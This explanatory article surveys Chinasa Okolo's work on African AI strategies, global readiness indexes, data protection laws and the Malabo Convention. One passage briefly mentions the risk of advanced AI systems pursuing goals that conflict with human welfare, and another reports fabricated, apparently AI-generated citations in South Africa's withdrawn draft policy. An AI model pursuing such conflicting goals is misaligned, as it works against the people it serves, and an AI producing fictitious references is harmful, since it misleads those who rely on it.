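# Chinasa T. Okolo on African National AI Strategies and Policies

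## Who is Chinasa Okolo, and which African AI policies does she analyse?

Chinasa T. Okolo is a computer scientist and policy researcher who studies how African governments plan for and try to govern artificial intelligence (AI). Mauritius published Africa's first national AI strategy in 2018, and by Okolo's count more than 20 African countries had a strategy or something close to one by April 2026. These documents are seldom legally binding. Okolo reads them alongside national data protection laws and the agreements of the African Union, an organisation of 55 member states.

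Okolo trained as a computer scientist before turning to AI policy. She says she grew up in Kansas City, Missouri, in a family of Nigerian immigrants, studied at Pomona College, and finished a doctorate at Cornell University in 2023. For her doctorate, she used ethnographic methods to study how frontline health workers in rural India perceive and value AI, and examined how developers could make a system's output understandable to people new to the technology. She later became a fellow at the Brookings Institution, a think tank in Washington, and founded Technecultura, a research institute that also advises governments on AI strategies and standards. According to the Global Inclusive Growth Summit's speaker profile *Dr. Chinasa T. Okolo*, she is also a policy specialist at the United Nations Office for Digital and Emerging Technologies.

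Okolo has helped write the kind of policies she studies. She was a drafting member for Nigeria's national AI strategy and worked on the African Union's Continental AI Strategy. She describes her African Union role as "consulting and drafting", while the Social Science Research Council's profile *Chinasa T. Okolo* lists her only as a consulting expert. She therefore has some inside knowledge of how both documents were drafted, and a stake in the result.

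### Strategies, frameworks, regulation and data protection

A national AI strategy is a government plan that sets goals and priorities for AI, usually without legal force. Kenya launched one in March 2025 that runs to 2030. It is largely a plan to build infrastructure. Williams (2026), in *Kenya, Nigeria and Rwanda publish national AI plans*, lists fibre and mobile networks, data centres, and datasets for training models locally, with a target of more than 100,000 km of optic fibre by 2027. *State of AI Policy in Africa 2025* (Onunwa and Shehu, 2025) reports that the government committed 152 billion shillings (about $1.1 billion) to the plan. That is one of the largest AI budgets in Africa.

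An AI policy framework gives more detail on how developers should build AI and who should oversee them, but it is still not a law. South Africa issued one in 2024 and, Williams reports, remained at that stage in December 2026.

In *Understanding Africa's AI Governance Landscape*, a study for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, Munga and Quansah (2025) found that African AI strategies and policies take much the same approach. In the textbook distinction, a strategy is a road map, while a policy lays down more specific guidelines and principles. Whether an African document is titled a strategy or a policy is therefore a weak guide to what it contains.

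AI regulation means binding rules on AI that an authority can enforce, and Africa has very little of it. Mauritius, for example, has had rules since 2021 for financial firms that use robots or AI to give investment advice, but Onunwa and Shehu note that these apply only to investment services. Okolo wrote in early 2024 that no African country had implemented formal AI regulation. She was right about general rules but left out the Mauritian ones.

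General AI laws were still proposals in mid-2026. The legal scholars Kinfe Yilma and Grace Mutung'u wrote that June, in allAfrica's *AI Regulation in Africa*, that Kenya and Ethiopia had tabled draft AI laws and that Morocco, Egypt and Nigeria were considering legislation. Kenya's bill would create an AI commissioner and an advisory committee to regulate AI systems.

Data protection laws, which govern how organisations may collect, use, store and transfer personal data, are far more common. Ethiopia, for example, has no law specific to AI but passed its Personal Data Protection Proclamation in 2024. Okolo put the number of African countries with such laws at about 36 of 54 in early 2024, and Onunwa and Shehu put it at 35 in October 2025, so both figures are approximate.

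These laws already apply to some uses of AI. In *The African Union's Continental AI Strategy*, Akana and King'ori point out that several restrict automated processing of personal data where the outcome has legal or similarly serious effects for someone. They add that the data protection authorities of Senegal and Morocco have acted against facial recognition. This overlap is partly why Okolo treats data protection as a route to AI rules.

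### Two continental documents

The Malabo Convention, formally the African Union Convention on Cyber Security and Personal Data Protection, is a treaty covering electronic commerce, personal data and cybersecurity. The African Union's assembly adopted it in 2014, but it needed 15 ratifications to take effect. Mauritania provided the fifteenth on 9 May 2023, according to Data Protection Africa's *AU's Malabo Convention set to enter force after nine years* (2023). The treaty entered into force that June.

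The treaty binds only the states that have ratified it. Benin, for example, signed in January 2015 but still had not ratified it, according to the status list that the African Union (2024) published in July 2024. According to EU Cyber Direct's *Africa's Cybersecurity Treaty Enters into Force*, the states that had not ratified the treaty when it took effect included Egypt, Algeria, Nigeria, South Africa, Kenya, Morocco and Ethiopia. These are most of the continent's large economies and include several of the countries with the most developed AI plans.

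Countries have been slow to ratify the treaty. Chatham House's *The AU can help African countries adopt the UN cybercrime convention* (2025) reports that 16 of 55 had done so as of October 2025, and the Youth Democracy Cohort (2026), an advocacy group, has since put the number at 20. Chatham House blames the treaty's design, which combines three subjects in one instrument. African governments have instead generally passed separate laws on cybersecurity and data protection, with differing definitions of cybercrime and standards of evidence.

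*How AI is impacting policy processes and outcomes in Africa* (Asiegbu and Okolo, 2024) describes the treaty as "ratified by the African Union in 2023". This shorthand can mislead, because the Union adopts a treaty but each state ratifies it separately, and most states had not ratified this one.

The Continental AI Strategy is a different sort of document. The African Union's Executive Council, in which all the member states sit, approved it in July 2024. Akana and King'ori summarise it as five areas of focus (benefits, capabilities, risks, investment and cooperation) broken down into fifteen action points. Under it, governments should:

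- write national AI strategies of their own, after open consultation;
- apply and where necessary amend the laws they already have on data protection, cybersecurity and consumer protection;
- set up independent institutions to oversee AI and offer redress to people it harms.

The timetable runs from 2025 to 2030. The first two years are for setting up governance structures, writing national strategies and raising money. A review follows in 2027, and work on the core projects starts in 2028.

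The Center for News, Technology & Innovation, a research group, notes in *Sub-Saharan Africa* that the strategy does not bind individual countries and leaves implementation to national and regional bodies. National governments therefore make most of the important decisions, and their documents make up most of what Okolo analyses.

### How many countries have a strategy?

In a March 2024 commentary for Brookings, *Reforming data regulation to advance AI governance in Africa*, Okolo listed seven African countries with national AI strategies: Benin, Egypt, Ghana, Mauritius, Rwanda, Senegal and Tunisia. In 2026, she put the number at over 20 in *Strategic Geopolitical Competition and Africa's AI Future*.

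Much of that increase is real. Munga and Quansah record five new national documents in 2024, from Ethiopia, Libya, Mauritania, Nigeria and Zambia, and three more in the first quarter of 2025, from Côte d'Ivoire, Kenya and Namibia. But Okolo's second figure covers a broader category than her first. The first covers countries that had "drafted" strategies, for which she cites a 2022 conference paper by Kutoma Wakunuma and colleagues. The second covers both strategies and policy frameworks.

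A count from the same month as Okolo's second one shows how much the total depends on what is included. *AI governance in Africa* (2026), published by the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development, a group of mostly rich countries, has a table of African strategies based on information up to April 2026. It gives adoption dates for 17 countries, counting Zimbabwe once although it appears under both 2023 and 2026. Adding South Africa, Togo and Uganda, which have a policy framework or a strategy still in preparation, brings the total to 20. Okolo's "over 20" is close to this higher figure.

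Drafts cause much of the disagreement. The OECD dates Ghana's strategy to 2023 and cites a text covering 2023 to 2033. Akana and King'ori, writing after the continental strategy came out in mid-2024, still placed Ghana among the countries working to define a national strategy. *Education-centered critical policy analysis of AI* (2026), a study of Ghana's plan for schools and universities, cites a 2025 ministry document whose vision runs to 2035. An author would therefore list Ghana from 2023 or 2025, depending on which text they accept. Nigeria has the same problem on a smaller scale, since Munga and Quansah date its strategy to 2024 and the OECD to 2025.

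Sources differ on whether to call a document a strategy or a policy. Okolo and the OECD both count Rwanda's, titled *The National AI Policy*, as a strategy, while Akana and King'ori describe Rwanda as the only country with a national policy. Munga and Quansah count the two types separately, and in September 2025 they had twelve strategies and three policies.

Some differences are harder to explain. Munga and Quansah report that Namibia published a strategy in early 2025, but Onunwa and Shehu describe it as still drafting one that October, and the OECD's table omits Namibia. Onunwa and Shehu also complain that many strategies are unpublished or hard to obtain, which may explain some of the disagreement. Any single total is best read as correct to within a few countries.

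### Her writings on African AI policy

Okolo has published a great deal, and much of what she has written on African strategies is short commentary for a general audience. There are fewer peer-reviewed papers. The pieces that bear most directly on national policy are these, in order of date:

- *AI in the Global South* (November 2023), a Brookings commentary on making AI governance more inclusive.
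- *Reforming data regulation to advance AI governance in Africa* (March 2024), the very short Brookings commentary with the list of seven countries.
- *How AI is impacting policy processes and outcomes in Africa* (May 2024), a Brookings commentary with Charles Asiegbu of the Nigerian Economic Summit Group.
- *Operationalizing Comprehensive Data Governance in Africa* (2024), a journal article on data rules.
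- *Case studies of AI policy development in Africa*, a peer-reviewed paper by Diallo, Smith and colleagues (2025), with Okolo as third author. It tests readiness indexes, the rankings that score how prepared countries are to use or govern AI, against four African cases. Some lists date it to 2024, when it was a conference paper.
- *AI is Not Africa's Savior* (2025), a Brookings commentary against technosolutionism, the belief that technology can solve social problems.
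- *Corporate Interests Must Not Co-Opt Africa's AI Moment* (2026), an opinion piece in *The Pan-African Review*.
- *Strategic Geopolitical Competition and Africa's AI Future* (April 2026), an essay for the Social Science Research Council on how outside powers compete for influence over African AI.
- *Artificial intelligence and data governance in Africa* (November 2026), a mapping study by Okolo, Abiero and Musoni for the European think tank ECDPM. It covers data protection laws, data strategies and AI strategies in every African region.

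Okolo lists five other pieces from 2026 as forthcoming. Two closely concern national policy: a journal article, *Charting New Frontiers for Governance and Democracy in Africa's AI Era*, and a policy brief on the barriers that African AI startups face. The others are a working paper on African engagement in international AI cooperation and two handbook chapters. One chapter covers the exploitation of African data, and the other, written with Mubarak Raji, covers the place of the "majority world" in global AI governance.

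## What did she and her co-authors find when they compared countries?

Okolo and five co-authors compared Mauritius, Egypt, Kenya and Angola, and concluded that global readiness indexes fail to capture how well African countries are preparing for AI. They found gaps in the indexes' African data, but their accounts of the four countries give a more mixed picture. These accounts suggest that the leading index rated Egypt and Kenya too low, Mauritius too high and Angola about right.

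Kadijatou Diallo and Jonathan Smith designed the study and analysed the indexes. Okolo and three researchers from the Equiano Institute in Nairobi did the country analyses. The authors finished revising in January 2024, so these accounts describe policy up to about the end of 2023.

### Which indexes cover Africa?

Okolo and her co-authors reviewed seven frameworks for assessing AI readiness. Three rate whole countries, and the other four are meant for US states, Indian cities or companies. For each framework, they counted how many of the African Union's 55 member states had a value for at least one indicator, which is a generous test.

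| Framework | What it assesses | Indicators | African Union states covered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oxford Insights Government AI Readiness Index | Countries | 39 | 52 |
| Stanford AI Index | Countries | 9 (2021 edition) | 16 (2023 edition) |
| Brookings AI policy analysis | Countries | 11 | No figure |
| Cisco AI Readiness Index | Companies | 49 | 1 |
| AI Readiness Framework | Companies | 8 | No figure |
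| Indian city data maturity framework | Cities | 22 | No figure |
| Stanford analysis of US states | US states | 5 | No figure |

Thin coverage has led to factual errors. Stanford University's 2021 report listed only Kenya and Tunisia as African countries that had announced AI strategies, although Mauritius had published one in 2018. Stanford did not correct the omission until 2023.

The authors based the rest of their analysis on the index by Oxford Insights, a British research organisation, because it covered the most African states. It left out Somalia, Equatorial Guinea and the Sahrawi Republic. Oxford Insights ranks only countries with values for more than half of its indicators, which Somalia and Equatorial Guinea did not have.

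### What happens when data is missing?

Diallo and colleagues argue that gaps in the underlying data lower African scores. Their main example is an open data indicator, which is meant to show how much data is available for training AI models. Oxford Insights takes it from the Global Data Barometer, a survey of 109 countries that includes only 23 African states. According to the study, every country without data gets a zero.

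Suppose, for example, that a country scores 60, 50, 50 and 40 on four of the five indicators in a group, and nobody has measured the fifth. The average of the four scores is 50. If the index's compilers enter a zero for the fifth, the average falls to 40, though nothing about the country has changed. If they instead enter the average for similar countries, say 30, the result is 46.

Oxford Insights generally used the second method. The *Government AI Readiness Index 2022* (Rogerson and colleagues, 2022) explains that, for most indicators with gaps, Oxford Insights filled in the average for countries in the same region and income group. It does not name the exceptions, so open data could be one of them. Oxford Insights made no estimates for five countries that lacked usable peers, and Seychelles was the only African country among them. *Data Critique*, a UCLA project page on the 2024 edition,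 describes the same approach. By then, Algeria and Libya were also on the list of countries without estimates, along with Seychelles.

Even if the study is right about the zeros, a single indicator has a limited effect on a country's total score. The index averages indicators into dimensions, dimensions into three pillars, and the pillars into a total out of 100, with equal weights at each level. Open data is one of five indicators in its dimension, which is one of three in its pillar. A country that deserved full marks and got zero would lose 100 × 1/5 × 1/3 × 1/3, or about 2.2 points. That could still affect its rank, because many countries have similar scores. An extra 2.2 points would have moved Kenya up nine places in 2022.

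Filling gaps with regional averages also means a country that has done better than its neighbours gets no credit for it until someone collects the data.

The study's second example is the indicator for the quality of engineering degrees. The authors say it relies on the QS World University Rankings, where they found African universities only from South Africa and Egypt. Another global ranking had universities from five African countries in its top 1,000. They say more research is needed to determine whether the rankings are biased against African countries. However, Oxford Insights lists its source as QS's separate ranking for engineering and technology, so the authors may have checked the wrong table.

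### What does the index reward?

The index's weights create a larger problem, which the authors do not discuss. Whether a government has a national AI strategy is the only indicator in the "vision" dimension, which makes up a quarter of the government pillar, so having a strategy is worth up to 8.3 points of the total. A data protection law is worth at most 1.7 points because it is one of five indicators in its dimension.

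A government can thus gain five times as much from publishing a strategy as from passing a data protection law. Diallo and colleagues complain that global assessments pay too little attention to national AI strategies. This index gives a lot of weight to whether a country has one, but Oxford Insights does not grade what it contains.

The weights also affect how much countries could gain from the authors' advice. For each country, they chose one area of policy and argued that progress there could "drastically improve" its score. That was plausible for Kenya, which did not launch a national AI strategy until 2025. If Kenya got no credit for vision in 2022, a strategy alone would have lifted it from 90th place to 66th. The claim was much less plausible for Mauritius, where they recommended better data protection. The country already had a data protection law, so amending it could have added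 at most 1.7 points.

### The four countries

The 2022 results below are now mainly of historical interest, since Oxford Insights has published newer editions. According to CADE's *Oxford's Government AI Readiness Index 2025 released*, the 2025 edition increasingly emphasizes public trust, transparency and oversight. Rwanda and Nigeria were not in the four-country study but are included for comparison.

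| Country | World rank (of 181) | African rank | Total | Data and infrastructure | Government | Technology sector |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mauritius | 57 | 1 | 53.38 | 60.34 | 68.65 | 31.16 |
| Egypt | 65 | 2 | 49.42 | 48.72 | 63.46 | 36.07 |
| Kenya | 90 | 6 | 40.36 | 51.95 | 40.36 | 28.76 |
| Rwanda | 93 | 7 | 40.20 | 39.19 | 53.28 | 28.14 |
| Nigeria | 97 | 9 | 39.10 | 49.31 | 44.91 | 23.08 |
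| Angola | 163 | 38 | 24.77 | 37.99 | 21.33 | 14.98 |

Okolo and her co-authors chose four countries at different stages of development. They passed over Nigeria, South Africa and Rwanda because other researchers had already written about them at length. The published version of the study mistakenly calls the four chosen countries the "top 4 African countries".

**Mauritius.** The authors credit Mauritius with early planning. Its 2018 digital plan led to a national AI council and included training for workers. They see weak data protection as its main problem and argue that the index doesn't show this, but they contradict themselves about the country's data score. They write in one passage that the score fails to reflect the weak rules, and in another that it "reveals its need for improvement". Oxford Insights counts data protection laws under the government pillar, where Mauritius had the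 best score in Africa. If the index overstates Mauritius's data protection, the error is mostly in that pillar.

**Egypt.** Egypt set up a national AI council in 2019 and introduced a charter for responsible AI in April 2023. The study reports that Egypt's strategy allocates $318 million to digital transformation projects. Technology was the country's lowest-scoring pillar, but the authors argue that this score doesn't account for the government's efforts to attract investment. In 2022, for example, the government made companies easier to register and lowered the minimum capital for one-person firms.

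They have a point about these reforms, because Oxford Insights measured business red tape with a 2019 survey, which could not have picked up changes made three years later. The low technology score is weaker evidence, because technology was the lowest pillar for all four countries in the study and even for the United States, which ranked first in the world. Egypt's technology score was the third highest in Africa. Okolo and her co-authors also cite Egypt's lead in AI research papers and research spending, but the index already counts both.

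**Kenya.** The government created an AI taskforce in 2018 and later adopted a ten-year digital plan running to 2032. In September 2023 President William Ruto told the technology ministry to draft AI legislation. Given this work, the authors consider Kenya's government score of 40.36 too low. But their evidence is mostly plans and instructions, and they do not show how far Kenya had carried them out. Such plans could reasonably count for little in an index that measures what a government has in place.

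The authors agree with the index's rating of Angola. They describe a country that depends on oil, has a legacy of corruption and struggles to pay for public education. University staff had gone on strike three times in two years. About 44% of Angolans lacked clean water, which the authors call an understandably greater concern than AI. Angola did have a data protection law and had signed agreements with the United Arab Emirates on a digital strategy.

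Their advice for Angola is the most detailed in the study. They want the government to invest in electricity and data infrastructure, teach more science and technology in schools, and recruit local experts to help shape AI rules. They also suggest setting up AI institutes modelled on the research centre of Sonangol, the national oil company.

### Does Mauritius's data law leave out private firms?

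The study's most serious criticism of Mauritius is that its Data Protection Act covers individuals and public bodies but neglects private firms. The text of the *Data Protection Act 2017* does not support this. The Act places its main duties on a "controller", meaning "a person who or public body which" decides why and how to process personal data. In law, "person" normally includes companies. The Act uses a separate term, "individual", for a living human being, and the authors may have confused the two.

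Other provisions also suggest that the Act covers private companies. It applies to anyone who processes data through "an office, branch or agency" in Mauritius. Its section on scope exempts household use and some exchanges of information between government bodies, but not private companies. In *The Data Protection Act, amended 2017*, the Commonwealth, an intergovernmental association, describes the law as covering "public and private bodies". According to the law firm DLA Piper's *Data Protection in Mauritius*, controllers that fail to register risk a fine of up to 200,000 rupees or up to five years in prison.

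Okolo and her co-authors also doubt that Mauritius can enforce the law, because they find the country's powers of prosecution unclear. The data protection commissioner can investigate complaints, demand documents and order an organisation to fix a breach. Ignoring such an order without a reasonable excuse is a crime, punishable by a fine of up to 50,000 rupees and up to two years in prison. The law gives the commissioner substantial powers, but this does not show how often the commissioner uses them.

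Some of the criticism holds up better. The Act has no section on data portability, the right to move one's data from one service to another, which European Union law provides. The authors also worry about how the state handles data, citing civil society groups' concerns about official access to security camera footage and a compulsory re-registration of mobile users. The exemption for government bodies adds to this concern because it lets ministries share information on a "need-to-know basis" outside the Act. The gap in the law therefore favours the state over private firms, which is closer to the opposite of what the authors describe.

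### The five proposed indicators

Diallo and colleagues want future assessments to include five more indicators:

- **Foundational technology infrastructure:** national policies on data protection, communications technology, digital government and technical skills.
- **Speed of adoption:** how fast a country takes up new technology, as many African countries did with mobile phones and mobile banking.
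- **Enabling environment for AI legislation:** existing and proposed AI rules, and whether the government has a dedicated AI agency or working group.
- **Economic and development context:** national income, human development, and sources of funding other than venture capital.
- **Geopolitical context:** history and regional ties, including how well prepared a country's neighbours and trading partners are.

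Measuring the speed of adoption is the clearest improvement. Most indexes record where a country stands in a given year, so a poor country that is catching up quickly can look the same as one that is making no progress. An assessor could calculate the rate of change from data the indexes already collect. The indicator for AI legislation would also help, since it requires someone to read the laws. Okolo and her co-authors suggest using Laws.Africa, an open collection of African legislation, as a source.

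The last two are harder to justify as measures of readiness. A low income may explain why a government has done little about AI, but it does not make the country better prepared. Capable neighbours may make progress easier, but a country should not score higher for that alone. Both would work better as background to a ranking than as part of the score.

Okolo and her co-authors do not test any of the five new indicators. They give no weights or scores, even for their own four countries, so nobody can tell whether the indicators would change the rankings or predict anything better than the old ones. They also have no comparison group outside Africa. Oxford Insights warns that its scores for several Pacific island states rely heavily on estimated data, so some of the problems Okolo and her co-authors found probably affect poorly measured countries everywhere.

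The four cases do not agree, and even if they did, four would be too few to establish a general bias. Okolo and her co-authors describe the study as a preliminary assessment and a framework for more detailed country research, which is fair. The study makes a good case for reading a country's laws alongside its score, though the error about private firms in Mauritius shows that the laws need to be read carefully.

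### Rwanda and Nigeria

In *Shifting the narrative on AI in Africa*, a July 2024 Brookings podcast interview, Okolo discussed two countries missing from the study. She called Rwanda "very impressive" because, to her knowledge, it was the first African country to draft a national AI policy rather than a strategy. She added that there was no real indication that Rwanda, or any other African country, had formally passed one.

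Rwanda's document had been public since at least May 2022, when *AI in Africa* (Adams, 2022) named Rwanda among the countries that had published comprehensive AI strategies. This shows that others considered the text a finished strategy, but a country can publish a strategy without formally adopting it, so Okolo may still have been right to call it a draft two years later. Only a few months before the interview, she had counted Rwanda among the seven countries with drafted strategies.

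Rwanda has also committed public money to its plans. Asiegbu and Okolo point to its Seed Investment Fund, through which the government invests in AI startups alongside private investors.

In Nigeria's case, Okolo was most interested in how the government wrote its strategy. In April 2024 it held a workshop for experts from the country and its diaspora. She thought other governments could copy this approach to find skills they may lack at home. She was less sure about Nigeria's speed, which she said "could be good; it could also be bad", and stressed that a thorough document takes care. She helped draft the strategy, so she was not a neutral judge of the process.

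When the host asked about Mauritius and Egypt, Okolo praised both for acting early but said it was hard to tell what their strategies had achieved. Many African strategies set economic targets for 2030, 2045 or 2050, so there was little to measure yet. She also warned that "AI strategies cannot take the place of effective AI regulation".

### The 2026 mapping and the strategies today

Okolo and colleagues extended the comparison to every African region in their November 2026 mapping study. They found that many countries had begun to develop data protection rules and AI strategies, but progress was uneven. They also concluded that governance frameworks still did too little to connect AI with data, even though each depends on the other.

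The four-country study gave each government one main priority, while the 2026 paper argues that governments need to work on data infrastructure, capable institutions, regional coordination and ethical accountability at the same time. This advice is probably more realistic about what good governance takes, but it is harder to follow for a country like Angola, which has little money or staff to spare.

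All five of the other countries discussed here now have a national strategy or policy, but they are at different stages:

- **Mauritius** is putting more money and political attention into AI. allAfrica's *IA* (2026) reports that the 2026–27 budget is the first to treat AI as a pillar of economic growth, and that it includes training for 50,000 people. In August the government began surveying businesses on how they use and manage AI, to measure progress against its national strategy, according to Whitehead (2026), in *Mauritius Launches Business AI Adoption and Governance Survey*. That could supply some of the evidence Okolo found lacking in 2024. The technology minister, Avinash Ramtohul, told the Mauritius Times, in *We cannot purchase our way into becoming an AI nation* (2026), that the country must build its own capability in government, universities, businesses and communities.
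- **Egypt** has one of the continent's more mature AI policies, in the view of Onunwa and Shehu.
- **Kenya** has moved furthest from its position in the study, now that it has both a strategy and a draft AI law.
- **Rwanda** still works from its National AI Policy.
- **Nigeria** has completed the strategy that was in preparation when Okolo gave her interview.

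## What do the strategies lack, and what does she think should come first?

Okolo's main complaint about African AI strategies is that nobody can enforce them. She wants governments to follow up with binding rules, starting with reforms to the data protection laws most countries already have. Later evidence largely supports her complaint. Her remedy is practical, but it would not cover some of the uses of AI that worry her most.

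### Why a strategy is not enough

A government can miss every target in its AI strategy without breaking the law, and someone harmed by an AI system cannot sue under that strategy. In her July 2024 Brookings interview, Okolo said that regulation should restrict AI in sensitive areas such as warfare, policing and legal work. She also wanted it to fund startups and research labs, improve science and computing education, and support local infrastructure. Only the restrictions need a law. A strategy can also include the other measures, and she acknowledged that many already discuss some of them.

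In *Strategy as Governance*, the legal scholars Yilma and Wodajo (2025) reach a similar conclusion. They note that strategies usually come before legislation and new agencies. The European Union, for example, published its strategy in 2018 and adopted its AI Act in 2024. By that standard, a country that published its strategy in 2024 or 2025 is not yet late in passing a law. Mauritius, however, still has no general AI law eight years after publishing its strategy.

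Yilma and Wodajo warn that African governments will be "settling for less" than other regions if they stop at strategies. They also have doubts about the African Union's continental strategy, which Okolo helped draft. They found no clear path in it from national strategies to legislation, and they think the drafters produced most of it in a few months in 2024 with United Nations talks on digital policy in mind. Moussa Faki Mahamat, who then chaired the African Union Commission, told ministers that the strategy would help Africa argue its position in those talks.

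### What have the strategies delivered?

In October 2025, Onunwa and Shehu scored African governments on how far they had moved from plans to action. They used twelve criteria, including funding, monitoring, legal backing and foreign partnerships, for a maximum of 24 points. Egypt and Ethiopia scored highest with 20, and Botswana scored lowest with 3.

More than half of the countries had published or drafted a strategy, but few had added budgets, laws or ways to monitor progress. In the third year of Benin's five-year plan, for example, most of its 123 actions were still at the planning stage. Rwanda's government had said it needed $76.5 million over five years but had no budget line for AI.

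The scores are rough. Onunwa and Shehu say they assessed 20 countries but score 24, and they give Tanzania both 10 and 13 points. Legal backing also adds little to a score, since Egypt and Ethiopia scored highest without an AI law. A high score is better evidence that a government is active than that it protects the public.

In *Intelligent Cause Prioritisation?*, Iluobe and Selvan (2026) examined what governments emphasise in strategies and policy frameworks from thirteen countries, along with 35 speeches, press releases and public statements. Every strategy heavily emphasised economic development, while attention to safety varied widely.

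Where governments did discuss safety, they focused on near-term problems such as disinformation, biased algorithms, privacy and job losses. Iluobe and Selvan found very little about longer-term risks, such as power concentrating in a few states or companies, or advanced AI systems pursuing goals that conflict with human welfare.

The table shows the twelve countries that appear in both studies.

| Country | Onunwa and Shehu: implementation score (of 24) | Iluobe and Selvan: attention to safety in the strategy |
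|---|---|---|
| Egypt | 20 | Low |
| Ethiopia | 20 | Medium to high |
| Kenya | 19 | Medium to high |
| South Africa | 19 | Medium |
| Nigeria | 18 | High |
| Senegal | 18 | Low |
| Zambia | 18 | Low |
| Ghana | 17 | Medium to high |
| Rwanda | 16 | Medium to high |
| Côte d'Ivoire | 15 | Low |
| Mauritania | 14 | Low |
| Benin | 13 | Low |

A country's progress on implementation is a poor guide to its attention to safety. Egypt and Ethiopia have the same implementation score but very different safety ratings. A good safety rating also may not reflect a government's priorities. Ethiopia's strategy rates medium to high for safety, but its leaders' speeches rate low.

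The safety ratings depend on the authors' judgement, and the authors don't report checking whether other readers would agree. They also thank Okolo for comments, so the study is not entirely independent of her.

### Why have governments been slow?

Okolo thinks the biggest reason is a shortage of people in government who understand AI and data. The second is that many governments have more urgent work. She said in the interview that education and health care should come before AI, and that some countries were dealing with war or civil unrest. Her March 2024 Brookings commentary also cites climate change, insecurity and corruption.

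South Africa's draft national AI policy, published for comment on 10 April 2026, is a later example of poor drafting. The news outlet News24 found that several of the academic journals the draft cited were fictitious, according to ITWeb's *SA's draft AI policy officially retracted* (2026).

The communications minister, Solly Malatsi, withdrew the draft on 26 April. He said in SAnews' *Minister announces withdrawal of draft AI Policy* (2026) that the most plausible explanation was that the document included AI-generated citations that nobody had properly verified. SAnews' *Cabinet approves withdrawal of AI policy* (2026) reports that the cabinet backed the decision in June so that officials could rework the text.

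South Africa's replacement AI policy is running late. Van Rooyen (2026) reports in *South Africa's AI policy team is racing a 30 November deadline* that the draft is due before the cabinet by March 2027 and will open for public comment only after that. In November, officials told a parliamentary committee that they had no mandate to brief it on the new draft. Whitehead (2026) reports in *SA Officials Fail to Brief Parliament on AI Policy Redraft* that members of parliament are now considering a dedicated AI law.

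The episode only partly supports Okolo's point about expertise. South Africa has many of the continent's leading AI universities and startups, as she said in 2024, and checking a reference requires care more than technical skill. Onunwa and Shehu had given the country 19 points just six months before the withdrawal.

Okolo also points to shortages outside government. The first two sets of figures below come from Okolo (2023), in *AI in the Global South*, and the rest from her April 2026 essay:

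- **Internet:** the share of Africans online rose from 8% in 2011 to 36% in 2021.
- **Electricity:** in sub-Saharan Africa, 80.7% of people in cities had a connection but only 30.4% in rural areas. The rural figure for South Asia was 98.3%.
- **Talent:** Africa has about 1% of the world's AI specialists. Estimates of their number run from 5,000 to 62,000.
- **Compute:** about 5% of African AI researchers can get the processing power they need. The other 95% rely on shared or free tools.
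- **Funding:** African AI startups raised $14 million in the third quarter of 2025, out of $47.8 billion worldwide. That is 0.03%, against 81.2% for the United States.

Some of these numbers are weak. The two estimates of the talent pool differ by a factor of twelve, and a three-month total for startup funding can depend on a few deals. The internet figure is five years old, and the compute figure comes from a 2024 United Nations analysis. But the gaps in electricity and funding are so large that better numbers probably wouldn't change her conclusion.

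### Her warning against technosolutionism

These shortages are also why Okolo distrusts large promises about AI. In April 2025 she attended the Global AI Summit on Africa in Kigali, where 49 of the African Union's 55 members signed a declaration on AI. Afterwards, in *AI is not Africa's savior*, Okolo (2025) criticised the mood there as technosolutionist.

Her main example was a report handed out at a session whose sponsors included Google. The report described AI as "the Only Way" to transform critical sectors in sub-Saharan Africa. Okolo argued that technology companies have a financial interest in such claims because they want to sell AI to African consumers, businesses and governments. She thinks governments are probably the largest market.

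Okolo still saw some benefit in the enthusiasm. Countries that want to take part in AI have to invest in electricity, telecommunications and education, and those investments would help people even if what she called the "AI bubble" shrank. For AI itself, she recommended methods that suit places with weak infrastructure, such as small language models, compressed models that need less computing power, and systems that run on a local device instead of in a data centre.

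Some of her claims about the technology also need updating. She wrote that AI systems were "quite far from being generally intelligent", and she rejected a speaker's prediction that artificial general intelligence would arrive by the end of 2025. In March 2025, the best models had a 50% success rate on software tasks that take a skilled person about an hour. The evaluation group METR reported that by November 2026, public models could manage tasks of up to 27 hours. AI has also proved several long-standing conjectures in mathematics.

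Okolo's statement about general intelligence is therefore much harder to defend than it was in 2025. Her point about language has held up better, because a model's success at software and mathematics does not show that it works well in most African languages. She considered it infeasible to build a large language model for every African language. Nigeria launched a model for Yoruba, Hausa and Igbo in 2025, but these are among the continent's most widely spoken languages.

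Her case against technosolutionism does not depend on AI being weak, since a better model is still of little use to a clinic without electricity. But as AI becomes more capable, countries lose more by ignoring it, and governments have a stronger reason to regulate it.

### Why data protection comes first

Okolo proposes starting with data protection because AI developers need data, and rules on data already affect what they can build. Most African countries also have a data protection law, and amending it should be easier than writing an AI law from scratch. By 2023, nearly all African countries had a digital ministry that could help improve these laws.

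Later in 2024, Okolo's *Operationalizing Comprehensive Data Governance in Africa* counted 38 of the African Union's 55 members as having data protection laws, up from about 36 in her earlier count. Malawi and Ethiopia had passed laws in the meantime, which would account for the increase. She also writes that 19 members had no such law, but subtracting 38 from 55 leaves 17. Onunwa and Shehu count fewer members with laws, so 38 may be slightly high.

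Okolo thinks these laws need reform because AI has changed what companies do with data. In 2023, for example, the video-call company Zoom changed its terms of service so that it could use customer data to train AI, then dropped the change after a public backlash. She wants updated laws to cover data quality, responsible sharing and transparency, as well as privacy.

She also wants protection for data workers, who label training data and moderate online content. Some in Kenya have taken Facebook to court over their working conditions and dismissals. Data protection law is poorly suited to this because it protects the people the data describes. Data workers need stronger protection under labour law, which Okolo also recommends reforming.

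She groups her proposals into a framework with the acronym RICE:

- **Reformation:** governments review their data laws for gaps and update related rules in areas such as health and education.
- **Integration:** they explain the changes to organisations, while civil society groups teach people about their rights.
- **Cooperation:** the African Union helps members align their laws and connects their data protection authorities.
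- **Enforcement:** a new continental authority helps national offices apply the rules and settles disputes.

Okolo would begin with regional blocs, since few states had adopted the Malabo Convention. She counted data protection laws in nine of the fifteen members of ECOWAS, the West African bloc. Working through ECOWAS has since become harder because, as she noted in 2025, several countries have left it. She also wants a new African Union treaty devoted to data protection. This would be slow, since the Malabo Convention took nine years to come into force.

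Enforcement has begun in some countries. Angola's regulator fined the phone company Africell in 2023 for collecting personal data without permission. South Africa's regulator fined the country's justice department 5 million rand (about $273,000) over poor security before a ransomware attack. Kenya's regulator fined four companies a total of more than 14 million shillings in 2023. Okolo cautions that organisations often ignore enforcement notices and that there is little information on whether they pay their fines.

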